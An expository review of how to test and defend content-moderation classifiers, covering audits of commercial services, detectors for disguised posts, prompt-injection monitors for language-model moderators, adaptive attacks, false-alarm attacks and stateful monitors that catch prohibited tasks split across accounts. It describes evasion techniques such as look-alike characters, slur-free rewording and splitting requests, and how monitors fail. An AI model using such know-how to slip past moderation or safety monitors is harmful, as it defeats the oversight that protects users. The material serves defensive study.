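A platform that buys its moderation from a supplier can run robustness tests without seeing the model. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial image services. They compared all three on 1,000 pornographic images and counted an attack as successful if a service flagged the original image but approved the altered one. Three of the alterations had no adjustable strength.

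| Service | Originals flagged, of 1,000 | Success of the fixed alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 1.8% to 44.0% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 0.8% to 6.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 1.3% to 8.1% |

The same alteration was the most successful against all three services, but it worked several times as often against Amazon's as against the others. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers turned each service's output into a decision. They counted an image as flagged by Amazon's service if it received any moderation label, but as flagged by Google's only if the service rated a violation as likely or very likely. A customer who chose different cut-offs would see different success rates.

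The success rate also depended on the type of image. Against OpenAI's service, the fixed alterations succeeded 16 to 35 percent of the time on a set of sexual, violent and self-harm images, compared with 1 to 8 percent on the pornographic ones. They succeeded most often on the self-harm images. On a collection of memes, some of them hateful, the rates were 14 to 21 percent, but the service had flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 originals. According to OpenAI's documentation, its hate category covers text input only, so the meme results are weak evidence of how well the service resists disguised hate.

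Alecci and colleagues used each service's decision on the original image as the baseline, without checking it against human labels. If a service wrongly flagged a harmless image and then approved the altered version, they counted the correct approval as a successful attack. They used a visual-similarity formula to limit the adjustable alterations, and no one judged whether the altered images still broke a policy. One such alteration succeeded more than 30 percent of the time against every service at a moderate similarity limit. In a separate analysis with no limit, another alteration eventually reversed the decision on every image that OpenAI's service had flagged. This result is much weaker evidence, because at high strengths an image may no longer show anything recognisable.

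### Commercial text services

Before testing resistance to evasion, a customer needs to know how a service handles ordinary material. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial text-moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. The team sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of labelled posts, roughly half hateful. The services may have changed since then.

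On Civil Comments, a collection of mostly explicit and fairly long comments, Amazon's service missed 8.1 percent of hateful comments and wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the others. On ToxiGen, whose computer-generated statements tend to express hatred without slurs, it wrongly flagged about the same share but missed 51.9 percent of hateful statements. Perspective's miss rate was 20.9 percent on Civil Comments and 75.4 percent on ToxiGen. Nobody had reworded the ToxiGen statements after a service rejected them. The services handled indirect language badly, so a manipulator could easily start by rewriting hateful comments without slurs.

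A low miss rate could be just as misleading. Google's service missed only 1.8 percent of the hateful comments in Civil Comments, but it also flagged 58.4 percent of the harmless ones. All five services tended to flag replies that opposed hate speech and descriptive statements that mentioned groups such as Muslims or gay people.

The choice of threshold caused some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective classified only 61.6 percent of statements correctly, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen hateful statement got a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 83 percent of the time. A customer could therefore reduce the errors by setting a different threshold, then test again on both hateful and harmless content.

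Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the mistakes to see why the services failed. Indirect hate accounted for 19 to 28 percent of the misses, depending on the service, and unusual spellings for no more than 3 percent. Most of the posts came from people who were not trying to evade the services, so the low figure for unusual spellings does not show that altered spelling is harmless. The readers also disagreed with the original label in 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses, so some of the measured error came from incorrect labels.

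### From a test score to daily misses

An attack success rate of 80 percent does not mean that a platform approves 80 percent of its prohibited posts. Most people who break the rules may make no attempt to disguise it. Let N be the number of prohibited posts, r the share that users rewrite to evade the classifier, m the ordinary miss rate and a the share of rewritten posts that the classifier approves. The number of misses is then

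N × ((1 − r) × m + r × a).

The example platform receives 10,000 prohibited posts a day and ordinarily misses 10 percent of them. If users rewrite 500 of these posts and 80 percent of the rewrites pass, the classifier approves 400 of the rewritten posts and 950 of the other 9,500, so daily misses rise from 1,000 to 1,350. With 100 rewritten posts the total would be 1,070, and with 2,000 it would be 2,400. The test score is the same in all three cases because the test doesn't measure how many people try to evade the classifier.

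The calculation assumes the 500 are a random selection of prohibited posts, some of which the classifier would have missed anyway. If users rewrite a post only after the classifier has removed it, all 400 successful rewrites are additional misses and the total is 1,400. The second calculation suits a robustness test that starts with caught posts, because the test's success rate applies only to those posts.

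The total number of misses doesn't identify the cause either. The 1,350 misses could result from about 1,170 rewritten posts, 40 percent of which evaded the classifier, or from no rewriting if drift raised the ordinary miss rate to 13.5 percent.

The success rate may differ on a live platform. A spammer who risks an account with every attempt may give up after two refusals, long before the twelfth round of an adaptive test. Human reviewers may also catch some rewrites that the classifier alone would approve. But once someone finds a disguise that works, others can copy it without any failed attempts of their own.

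## Checking a single post for signs of manipulation

A manipulation detector works separately from the moderation classifier and checks a post for signs that someone altered it to get it approved. It is most useful on approved posts, since a removed post has already failed to get through. An alarm is a reason to send the post to a reviewer rather than remove it, because the post may not break any rules. People also disguise permitted jokes, and some write in unusual ways.

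Many detectors alter the post in a way that should have little effect on how an unmanipulated post is classified, then measure how much the classifier's output changes. Successful manipulation often depends on exact characters or words, so a small change can undo its effect.

### Normalising and rescoring

The simplest detector converts a post to a standard form and scores both versions. If s(x) is the classifier's score for post x, and N(x) is the normalised post, the detector raises an alarm when

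s(N(x)) − s(x) > g,

where g is a gap that the operator chooses. A disguised threat might score 0.15 as submitted and 0.85 after normalisation, while a birthday greeting in decorative lettering might go from 0.01 to 0.02. A detector that counted unusual characters would flag both. This one flags only the threat.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written text, describes a typical sequence for normalising text. Its program replaces look-alike letters using a table, turns typographic quotation marks, dashes and fractions into plain ones, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The look-alikes need their own table because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, treats them as different letters. The researchers originally normalised both their training texts and the texts they scored, but stopped normalising the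 training texts after finding that this removed the altered examples the model could have learned from.

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, tested a normaliser developed at Meta on five hate-speech models whose training had included deliberately difficult examples. On one test set, the models averaged 74.1 out of 100 for unaltered text. Invisible characters lowered the average to 46.5, and normalisation raised it to 74.3. Simulated typing errors lowered the original average to 59.6, and normalisation made no difference because the normaliser does not correct spelling.

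The same team also asked cybersecurity specialists to write and disguise hateful texts, and gave them the normaliser's code halfway through the session. On the resulting 98 texts, normalisation raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the disguises were types the normaliser did not cover.

*Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, reports that six kinds of alteration changed 8.7 percent of the classifier's predictions, and that normalising the text first cut this to 3.0 percent. The result has a similar limit, because the researchers generated the alterations themselves, and they concede that it does not show protection against an attacker who adapts. A platform can use the repaired score for its decision and keep the gap between the original and repaired scores as evidence of disguise. But both studies measured how well normalisation repairs the classifier's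 decisions, so the platform would have to test for itself how many disguised posts a given gap catches.

Normalisation takes little computation. The program that Bitton and colleagues tested processed about 77 texts a second on one server, or 6.7 million a day, and the classifier needs to rescore only the posts that normalisation changed. Another method, which takes more computation, is to make an image of the text as it appears on screen and read the letters back from it. According to *Occluded Oculus* (2026), this could recover the letters that look-alikes had replaced.

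For a picture, the platform can save a copy at a standard size and quality, which may remove tiny pixel changes, and compare the classifier's scores for the original and the copy. It can also extract any words in the picture and send them to the text classifier. NIST cites work in which ten detectors of manipulated images were defeated, which is a reason not to rely on the score comparison alone.

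### Word-level tests

Normalisation does nothing about a disguise made of correctly spelt words. Programs that attack text classifiers often replace words with synonyms, and Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that the synonyms tend to be rarer than the words they replace. Their detector reverses the process. It looks up how often each word in a post occurs in the classifier's training data, and replaces each rare word with the most common word of similar meaning. It then scores the new version, X′. If f(X) is the classifier's confidence in its original decision on post X, and f(X′) its confidence in the same decision on the new version, the detector raises an alarm when

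f(X) − f(X′) > γ.

For an approved post, an alarm means that the classifier was more confident the post was permitted with its rare words than without them. To limit false alarms, the researchers set the threshold γ so that the detector flagged at most 10 percent of a set of unaltered texts.

The method requires one extra scoring and some dictionary lookups. It helps little when a group gives a common word a second meaning, because there is no rare word to replace. Mozes and colleagues did not settle whether it would catch substitutes as common as the original words. When they restricted the attacks to such substitutes in a first experiment, the attacks became much less effective.

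Density estimation instead asks whether a post looks normal from inside the classifier. Just before its decision, a classifier represents each text as a list of numbers, z, called its features. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, computed the features of ordinary training texts and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class k:

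p(z | k) ∝ exp(−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)).

Here μₖ is the average of the features in that class, and Σₖ describes how they vary together. A text far from the average, relative to the usual spread, gets a low density and is flagged. With 768 features and a limited number of texts, the estimate of Σₖ is unreliable, so the researchers first reduced the features to 100 and left out the most unusual training texts.

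Fitting the distribution took about 25 seconds and required no examples of attacks. But the detector needs the classifier's internal features, which customers of a commercial moderation service usually cannot get. Any post unlike the training texts can also have a low density, including honest posts about a new event or in new slang.

Both methods caught most altered texts but had a high rate of false alarms. The ranges in the table cover different attacks, and those for density estimation also cover two classifiers.

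| Detector | Test texts | Altered texts caught | Unaltered texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-guided substitution (Mozes and colleagues) | IMDb film reviews | 76.4–92.0% | 9.3% |
| Frequency-guided substitution | SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 57.0–74.7% | 11.4% |
| Density estimation (Yoo and colleagues) | IMDb film reviews | 87.8–98.9% | 10% |
| Density estimation | AG News, news items | 84.5–98.2% | 10% |
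| Density estimation | SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 48.0–74.1% | 10% |

Both detectors did worst on the SST-2 texts, which have a median length of 16 words, compared with 161 for the IMDb reviews. Many social media posts are closer in length to the SST-2 texts. The classifiers under attack sorted reviews by sentiment or news by topic, so the results may not carry over to classifiers that detect threats or fraud.

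Guided Perturbation Sensitivity uses the classifier's internal representation in another way. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, first rank the words of a text by how strongly the classifier's output depends on them. They then hide the top 20 words one at a time and measure how far the representation of the whole text moves. If e is the original representation and eₖ the representation with word k hidden, the sensitivity is

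sₖ = 1 − (e · eₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖).

The result is 0 if the representation keeps the same direction, and grows as the direction changes. The average sensitivity was 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in unaltered ones. A small neural network, trained on examples of both, uses the sequence of sensitivities and importance scores to classify a text as altered or unaltered.

Across three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, the detector's accuracy ranged from 75.5 to 96.8 percent and averaged 88.5 percent, on test sets where half the texts were altered. Accuracy averaged 77.5 percent when the hidden words were chosen at random, so ranking the words helps, but much of the accuracy doesn't depend on it. Each check requires ranking the words and running the classifier 21 times, although hiding only five words gave almost the same results.

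The detector's performance also depends on which attacks it was trained on. After training on character changes, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on similar changes but only 0.649 on one kind of word replacement.

### Comparing models that read different inputs

A platform can also run two classifiers on different forms of the same post and raise an alarm when their scores differ by more than a set amount. Breaking up familiar words may cause errors in a model that divides text into word fragments but have less effect on one that processes single characters. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a character-level model for a commercial toxicity service. The platform could also pair a model that receives the stored text with one that receives an image of the screen, or a model that scores a caption alone with one that scores the caption and its picture together.

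*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences hold up best when they depend on something an attacker can't easily manipulate, and gives disagreement between models as an example. The attacker then has to find one alteration that works on both models. If each of two independent checks misses 20 percent of altered posts, 4 percent get past both. False alarms add up, so if each check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest posts, together they flag almost 2 percent.

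Real models are not independent, and an alteration that fools one often fools another, so both can agree on the wrong answer. They also disagree for ordinary reasons, especially if one is small and the other is a large language model that handles sarcasm and context better. An operator should measure how often the two disagree on a random sample of posts, and treat only a larger gap than usual as a sign of manipulation. Running a second model on every post can also be expensive.

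### Instructions addressed to the moderator

A platform whose moderator is a language model also needs to detect prompt injection. One solution is a separate, dedicated model that estimates the probability q that a post contains an instruction to the moderator, and flags the post when q exceeds a threshold. The platform can then delete the suspect passage and rescore the rest to see whether the decision changes.

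*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitoring model written rules for detecting manipulation. The rules cover attempts to divert a model from its original task, override the developer's instructions, obtain secrets or change the form of the output. They also cover unrelated questions and links to outside websites. These last two rules make sense for an AI assistant reading a document for its user, but a platform would have to drop or narrow them because ordinary posts often contain questions and links.

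Each check requires another call to a model, and the monitoring model also has to process the hostile text. An author who suspects there is a monitoring model can address instructions to it as well.

Detectors of this kind often react to particular words. To measure this, *InjecGuard* (2024) identified words that were much more common in known attacks than in ordinary requests and used them to build three sets of 113 harmless sentences each. *CAPTURE* (2025) created more harmless examples in six subject areas because detectors that rely on keywords misclassify innocent text. On a platform, the people most likely to use such words innocently include programmers, security researchers and anyone complaining about automated moderation.

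According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the people who created the harmless sentences warned that their test might underestimate false alarms on realistic text. In a small test on 50 harmless samples, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found that false alarms clustered on Hebrew text, computer code and step-by-step tutorials. Tutorials and recipes contain many commands, but those commands are meant for the reader.

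### Identifying the kind of alteration

Attack identification goes beyond detection by trying to name the method that altered a post. Many attackers use the most convenient public tool, so the same traces may recur. To test attack identification, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, built a collection of about 1.5 million successfully altered texts. They ran twelve attack programs against three classifiers on each of six datasets, three of which contained abusive comments.

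Their system examines three kinds of evidence. It records surface features such as word length and unusual characters, uses language models to measure how improbable each word is in context, and collects the target classifier's internal responses. From these it estimates a probability for every known method a, and for "unaltered", then chooses

â = argmaxₐ P(a | x).

The system distinguished altered from unaltered texts with 84 to 97 percent accuracy. It named the method with 45 to 71 percent accuracy, compared with about 8 percent for random guessing among twelve possible answers. When the researchers left one attack out of the training data, their better system still recognised texts altered by that attack 86 percent of the time on average, but only 66 percent for the worst combination of attack and dataset.

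Collecting the evidence requires two extra language models and full access to the classifier. The system also has to train on attacks from the same subject area, and it confuses methods that work in similar ways. Xie and colleagues expect the task to be easier with several messages from one account, so a label on a single post is mainly useful for comparing it with others in a search for coordinated accounts. The researchers have not tested the system on real adversaries, and they warn that tools for tracing spammers could also expose dissidents who alter their writing to avoid surveillance.

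### How many alarms are true

A detector can have a high catch rate and still produce mostly false alarms, because manipulated posts are rare. Let A be the number of approved posts, M the number of those that someone manipulated, t the share of manipulated posts that the detector catches, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are true is

M × t / (M × t + (A − M) × f).

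Suppose 500 of the roughly 989,000 posts that the example platform approves each day are manipulated, and the detector catches 90 percent of those 500.

| Honest posts wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | about 98,900 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 450 | about 9,900 | 4.4% |
| 0.05% | 450 | about 490 | 48% |

The top row uses roughly the false-alarm rate at which Mozes, Yoo and their colleagues tested their detectors. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would need more than 1,600 hours a day to check every alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, they would need about 16 hours. An operator can lower the rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then catch fewer manipulated posts, so the 90 percent in the table is generous.

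Successful attacks were also rare in a public Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to manipulate an email assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 0.8 percent of submissions in the first phase and 0.3 percent in the second succeeded completely. The participants were all trying to attack the system, so the share of successful attacks in ordinary traffic would be far smaller.

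A platform can reduce the false alarms by applying a second detector to the posts that the first one flags. For the middle row of the table, a second detector that keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones would leave 405 true and about 490 false alarms. This assumes that the second detector does not make the same mistakes as the first, so two detectors that both react to rare words would do worse. Checking only widely viewed posts would also save work, but it would miss manipulation in small groups.

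Confirming that a detector has a low false-alarm rate takes a large sample. If a detector raises no false alarms on n honest posts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 339 harmless sentences in the *InjecGuard* test, an operator could therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 0.9 percent. Showing that it is below 0.05 percent would take about 6,000 honest posts with no false alarms.

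### Innocent text that sets off alarms

Some characters that look suspicious in English are legitimate in other languages. Thai, Khmer and Burmese do not normally put visible spaces between words, and Unicode provides an invisible space to mark where a line may break. *Institutional Books* (2026), a paper on processing scanned books, mentions this use. A detector that treated every invisible character as a sign of manipulation would keep flagging people who write these languages correctly.

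Mixed alphabets can also be innocent. People use foreign brand names mid-sentence, switch languages with relatives or write mathematical symbols. Others use decorative lettering in a profile, repeat letters for emphasis or replace part of a swear word with punctuation to be polite. Stripping accents can turn one word into another in languages such as Vietnamese, and the classifier then scores something the author did not write.

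*Institutional Books* uses two levels of normalisation. Light normalisation leaves the visible text intact, and the project publishes that version. Heavy normalisation loses information, so the software uses it only for internal comparisons and never stores the result. A moderation service can similarly score a heavily normalised version of a post but show reviewers the post as its author wrote it.

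Word-level tests are particularly prone to errors on posts written in dialect. A word can be common in a community but rare in the training data, so a frequency-based detector will replace it, perhaps with a word that means something else. Density estimation has the same weakness if few of the training texts came from that community.

A detector can have an acceptable false-alarm rate overall and still flag one group's honest posts far too often. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05 percent of all honest posts, and speakers of one dialect write 1 percent of those posts. If it flags 2 percent of the honest posts in that dialect, they account for about 200 of the 490 daily false alarms, while the rate for everyone else is only 0.03 percent. An operator should measure false alarms separately for each language, dialect and writing style it can identify.

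### False alarms made on purpose

An adversary may also want a detector to raise false alarms. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tested alterations that set off the detector but leave the classifier's decision correct. The alarm is right in one sense, since someone did alter the text, but the reviewer finds that the classifier had judged the post correctly. After enough such cases, the reviewer may start to ignore the detector.

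Rusert tested three detectors, including frequency-guided substitution, with several classifiers on four datasets of reviews and news. The attack's alterations lowered the frequency-guided detector's accuracy by about 60 percentage points on average, and the other two detectors' accuracy by just under 40. On one set of short film reviews, the frequency-guided detector flagged 79 to 94 percent of the altered texts. The classifiers' accuracy rose slightly, because the attack avoided changes that would make them misclassify a text.

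Three people then saw each text with the outputs of the classifier and the detector, and judged whether an attack was under way. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87 percent of unaltered texts and 67 percent of texts altered to fool the classifier, but on 41 percent of texts made to cause false alarms. The study used 40 texts of each kind, and the three people often disagreed with one another. It shows that people reject such alarms, but it did not follow reviewers long enough to show that they lose trust in the detector.

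Even a modest number of these posts could overwhelm the reviewers on the example platform. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 48 percent of alarms are true. If someone submits 2,000 harmless posts designed to set off the detector and half succeed, that share falls to 23 percent. However, Rusert's attack needed the confidence scores of both the classifier and the detector, and a platform has no reason to show either set of scores to posters.

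As a first defence, Rusert proposes checking the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm. Ordinary evasion tends to leave the classifier only slightly confident in the wrong answer, while the false-alarm attack leaves its confidence high. The detector therefore discounts alarms on posts the classifier is very sure about. On the news dataset, this raised the frequency-guided detector's accuracy on the false-alarm texts from 34.9 to 82.6 percent. But the share of real evasions it caught fell from 96.8 to 88.9 percent, so it missed more than three times as many. Retraining another detector on the false-alarm attack added only 5 to 9 points.

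The confidence check would also suppress the alarm for an evasion attempt that makes the classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. An operator can limit the damage by still sending a random sample of the suppressed alarms to reviewers.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Most of the detection rates above come from fixed attacks, in which the researchers altered the texts before running the detector and made no attempt to evade it. On a platform, people whose posts stop getting through will try something else, and the posts that then succeed will no longer resemble the test set.

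Yoo and colleagues measured part of the effect by testing an attacker who knew about density estimation and pushed the altered texts further past the classifier's decision boundary. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the detector ranks altered texts above unaltered ones, fell by 3 to 5 points. Adjusting the classifier with 80 previously caught examples recovered some of the loss. An attacker with full access to the model could evade the detector, but only by making changes that readers or other detectors would be more likely to notice.

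The difference can be larger for prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested AI agents that use tools against fixed attacks and adaptive ones, which are revised after each result. With one model, the success rate of the best attack against each defence averaged 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites two other studies in which adaptive attacks defeated eight defences more than 50 percent of the time and twelve defences more than 90 percent of the time. It adds that a detector with a 10 percent better score on a fixed test is usually no harder to evade in practice.

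More encouragingly, *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its detector missed few attacks and raised few false alarms against an attack method that used feedback to improve. That method had done well against undefended agents, so the test was serious, though it covered only one method on one set of tasks.

*RAISED* (2026) also tests an adaptive attack on its own defence, but the attacking program never had a partial success to build on. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness, and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

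The feedback in these experiments is also better than most posters would get. If an alarm sends a post to a reviewer without notifying its author, the author sees only a delay or a later removal and can't tell whether the classifier, the detector, a user report or a reviewer caused it. Adapting to the detector then takes more attempts, and each attempt gives the platform another post to examine.

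## Finding manipulation across accounts, over time and in training data

A check on a single post cannot show that someone submitted almost the same advertisement five minutes earlier and that the classifier removed it. Stateful detection looks for such repeated attempts by comparing each submission with earlier ones in the platform's logs. A platform can also look for accounts that act together, changes in the overall flow of posts, and false labels in the data that trains its next classifier.

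### Near-copies after a refusal

Comparing every submission in full with every earlier one would take too long. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, needed 23 minutes to compare one picture with a million others. Their method instead stores a compact fingerprint of each picture. It cuts the picture into many overlapping segments and uses a hash function to turn each segment into a number from which the segment is very hard to recover. It keeps 50 of these numbers, always choosing them by the same rule. A small edit changes only some segments, so near-copies share most of their numbers.

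Blacklight works on images, but Li and colleagues note that similar fingerprints had already helped to find plagiarised code and spam emails. For a post x with fingerprint F(x), a simple measure of its distance from an earlier post y is

d(x, y) = 1 − (number of values that F(x) and F(y) share) / 50.

The distance is 0 for an exact copy and 1 for two posts with nothing in common. In the following invented example, the classifier removes posts that score 0.70 or more, and someone uses two accounts to submit five versions of a prohibited advertisement. The distances are to the nearest earlier version from either account.

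| Version | Account | Values shared, of 50 | Distance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | – | 0.93 | Removed |
| 2 | A | 44 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Removed |
| 3 | A | 41 | 0.18 | 0.81 | Removed |
| 4 | B | 39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | Removed |
| 5 | B | 42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | Approved |

Suppose the platform counts any distance below 0.30 as a near-copy and raises an alert at the third near-copy in a day. If it keeps a separate history for each account, it never raises an alert, because account A submitted two near-copies and account B only one. If it knows the accounts are linked, it raises the alert at version 4, before the classifier has approved anything.

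The falling scores are further evidence, because five different scores can come in 120 orders and only one of those falls at every step. A random order would produce this pattern less than 1 percent of the time. But an honest user who receives a removal notice, takes out an insult and tries again will also submit near-copies with falling scores. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to read the last version and check whether it still breaks the policy.

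### How well stateful detection has worked

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the method for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They trained a neural network to convert pictures that look alike into similar lists of numbers, and kept a history of these lists for each account. Their detector measures the average distance from a new picture to its 50 nearest neighbours in the history, and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures.

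The service closes an account after each alarm, so the number of alarms is also the number of accounts an attacker would use up. One standard attack triggered 288 alarms on average before it produced a successful image, and another triggered 6,377. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to avoid their own detector. The best one succeeded 76 percent of the time and triggered 97 alarms on average. When they replaced the detector's neural network with a plain comparison of pixels, the same attack triggered only 12.

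Blacklight keeps one history of submissions for all users and rejects suspicious submissions instead of closing accounts. It detected most attacks within two to six submissions, although they needed thousands to succeed. When it rejected every submission it flagged, no attack succeeded. An attacker who kept opening new accounts still succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time against the 2019 method, which cleared its history after every alarm and so detected fewer than 2 percent of an attack's submissions.

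Later tests were less favourable to Blacklight. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested it on 100 harmless sequences of still pictures from video cameras, which naturally look alike. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged 96 of them in one test and all 100 in another. After the researchers tuned it to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 41 to 53 of 100 attacks. Two attacks that adapt to the detector succeeded 35 and 55 percent of the time against the recommended settings on the larger of two image collections. Neither succeeded on the smaller collection.

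Memes, news headlines and advertising templates cause the same problem on a platform as the camera pictures, since thousands of people post near-copies of them. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check, on whether the classifier's scores follow a pattern over time. They use the Ljung–Box test, which computes

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ² / (n − k),

where n is the number of similar submissions and ρₖ is the correlation between scores k steps apart. The sum runs over several values of k. Q is large when later scores depend on earlier ones, as they do when someone uses each result to choose the next attempt. The combined method detected all 100 attack sequences in both collections and flagged none of the innocent ones. The adaptive attacks also failed against its similarity check, but with only 20 images from each collection, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15 percent.

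A looser distance threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest near-copies. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a given false-alarm rate, and confirmed the trade-off on two detectors and up to a million images. The trade-off got worse as the attacker's submissions became more varied.

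These four studies all used images, and most of the attacks they tested need hundreds or thousands of submissions. Someone who rewrites a post by hand may need only three or four. Lee and colleagues' score test requires at least 15 similar submissions, so it would not run on the five advertisements in the example. Stateful methods also cannot detect an attacker practicing on a substitute model.

### Linked accounts

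An account's history helps little if the manipulator changes accounts after every refusal. *MalProtect* (2023), which applies stateful detection to malicious software, ignores accounts and compares each submission with recent ones from all users. It also drops old records gradually, because a detector that periodically erases its whole history has nothing to compare new submissions with after each erasure.

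Comparing posts across all accounts finds near-copies, but it also flags harmless ones, such as popular jokes. The platform can reduce these false alarms by giving more weight to copies from accounts that appear to belong together because they share a device, phone number, payment card or internet address. But families share devices, library visitors share computers, and a mobile network can put thousands of customers behind one address. A rare link, such as one payment card on 40 new accounts, is therefore much stronger evidence than a common one.

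Behaviour can link accounts too. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists signals researchers have used, including identical text, synchronised posting, and sharing the same images or sequence of hashtags. Researchers usually draw a network in which a line joins two accounts that behave alike, then look for densely connected groups. A Google survey covered by Help Net Security describes models that also compare the meaning of posts. One of them, built to find machine-written spam reviews, reportedly achieved 44 percent better precision than earlier methods.

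A group in such a network isn't necessarily a conspiracy. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) points out that common clustering methods always divide a network into groups, even when nobody is coordinating. It uses a statistical model to work out when a real campaign is detectable at all. In that model, combining M kinds of behaviour divides the detection threshold by √M, so using four kinds instead of one halves it. Network structure is still not enough to identify a campaign, since supporters of a football team may also post the same link and hashtag within minutes of a goal.

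Much of the coordination on platforms is crude enough to find. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts in a study of Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X. X had suspended 710,595 of them, or 96.79 percent, by the time the researchers checked. The suspensions suggest that most of the accounts broke X's rules, but not that they were all coordinated. Most of the activity was commercial, and political claims made up only 0.038 percent of the posts. We can learn little from these figures about careful manipulators, who vary their posts and would be harder for the researchers or X to find.

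*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among players of romance video games, proposes a graded response to linked-account signals. Human review would begin if the share of posts from accounts less than 30 days old reached twice the community's usual level. Other signals include very similar wording and a concentration of posts on one target. Two signals together would speed up the review, and three or more would make the posts less visible until a reviewer had looked at them. The researchers acknowledge that slow posting or varied wording would require other methods.

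Confirming that a group of accounts is coordinated does not establish who organised it. Bursztein reports that attackers have often bought fake support for legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent people punished. A platform that automatically penalised whoever benefited would therefore punish some innocent people, as some attackers intend.

### Adding up weak signals

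Each account in a group may submit something that looks only slightly suspicious, and none of the submissions may be near-copies of each other. AI services have this problem when someone splits a prohibited task across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines the suspicion scores of related conversations. A language model first scores each request from 0 to 1. The monitor then turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest of many clusters of similar conversations.

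Each cluster keeps its most suspicious examples. If s₁ to sₖ are the k highest scores in a cluster, the monitor calls for a closer look when

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > c,

where c is a threshold chosen on separate data. With k = 5 and c = 2.5, for example, five conversations that each score 0.55 would qualify, although a threshold of 0.70 would have let every one of them through. A language model then reads the suspicious conversations together and decides whether they form part of one prohibited task. It reads only a small fraction of the traffic, so about 99 percent of requests had almost no added delay.

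The researchers hid attempts to carry out hacking exercises among ordinary conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Combined scores | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
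| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Combined scores | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Combining the scores helps, but both monitors got worse as harmful conversations became rarer, and harmful conversations would be even rarer on a real service. On the example platform, a false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent would flag about 14,500 permitted posts a day, which would be unworkable.

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that a change of vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false alarms. The researchers responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters and removing duplicate examples. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules, because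 people reused variants of the same text even after switching accounts. This habit should also help platforms find rewritten posts.

### What the platform has to keep

Every method described so far requires the platform to store what people submit, including submissions from honest users and material it refused to publish. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' submissions longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Storing a fingerprint instead reduces the risk because nobody can simply read the original from it. Blacklight also mixes a secret random value into its hash function and can change that value when it erases old records.

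Fingerprints still reveal who shared what, because anyone with the secret value and a copy of a leaflet can compute the leaflet's fingerprint and look up which accounts sent it. For private messages, this amounts to a searchable record that a government could demand or a thief could steal. Records of shared devices and payment cards are just as sensitive, since they can connect an anonymous account to a named one.

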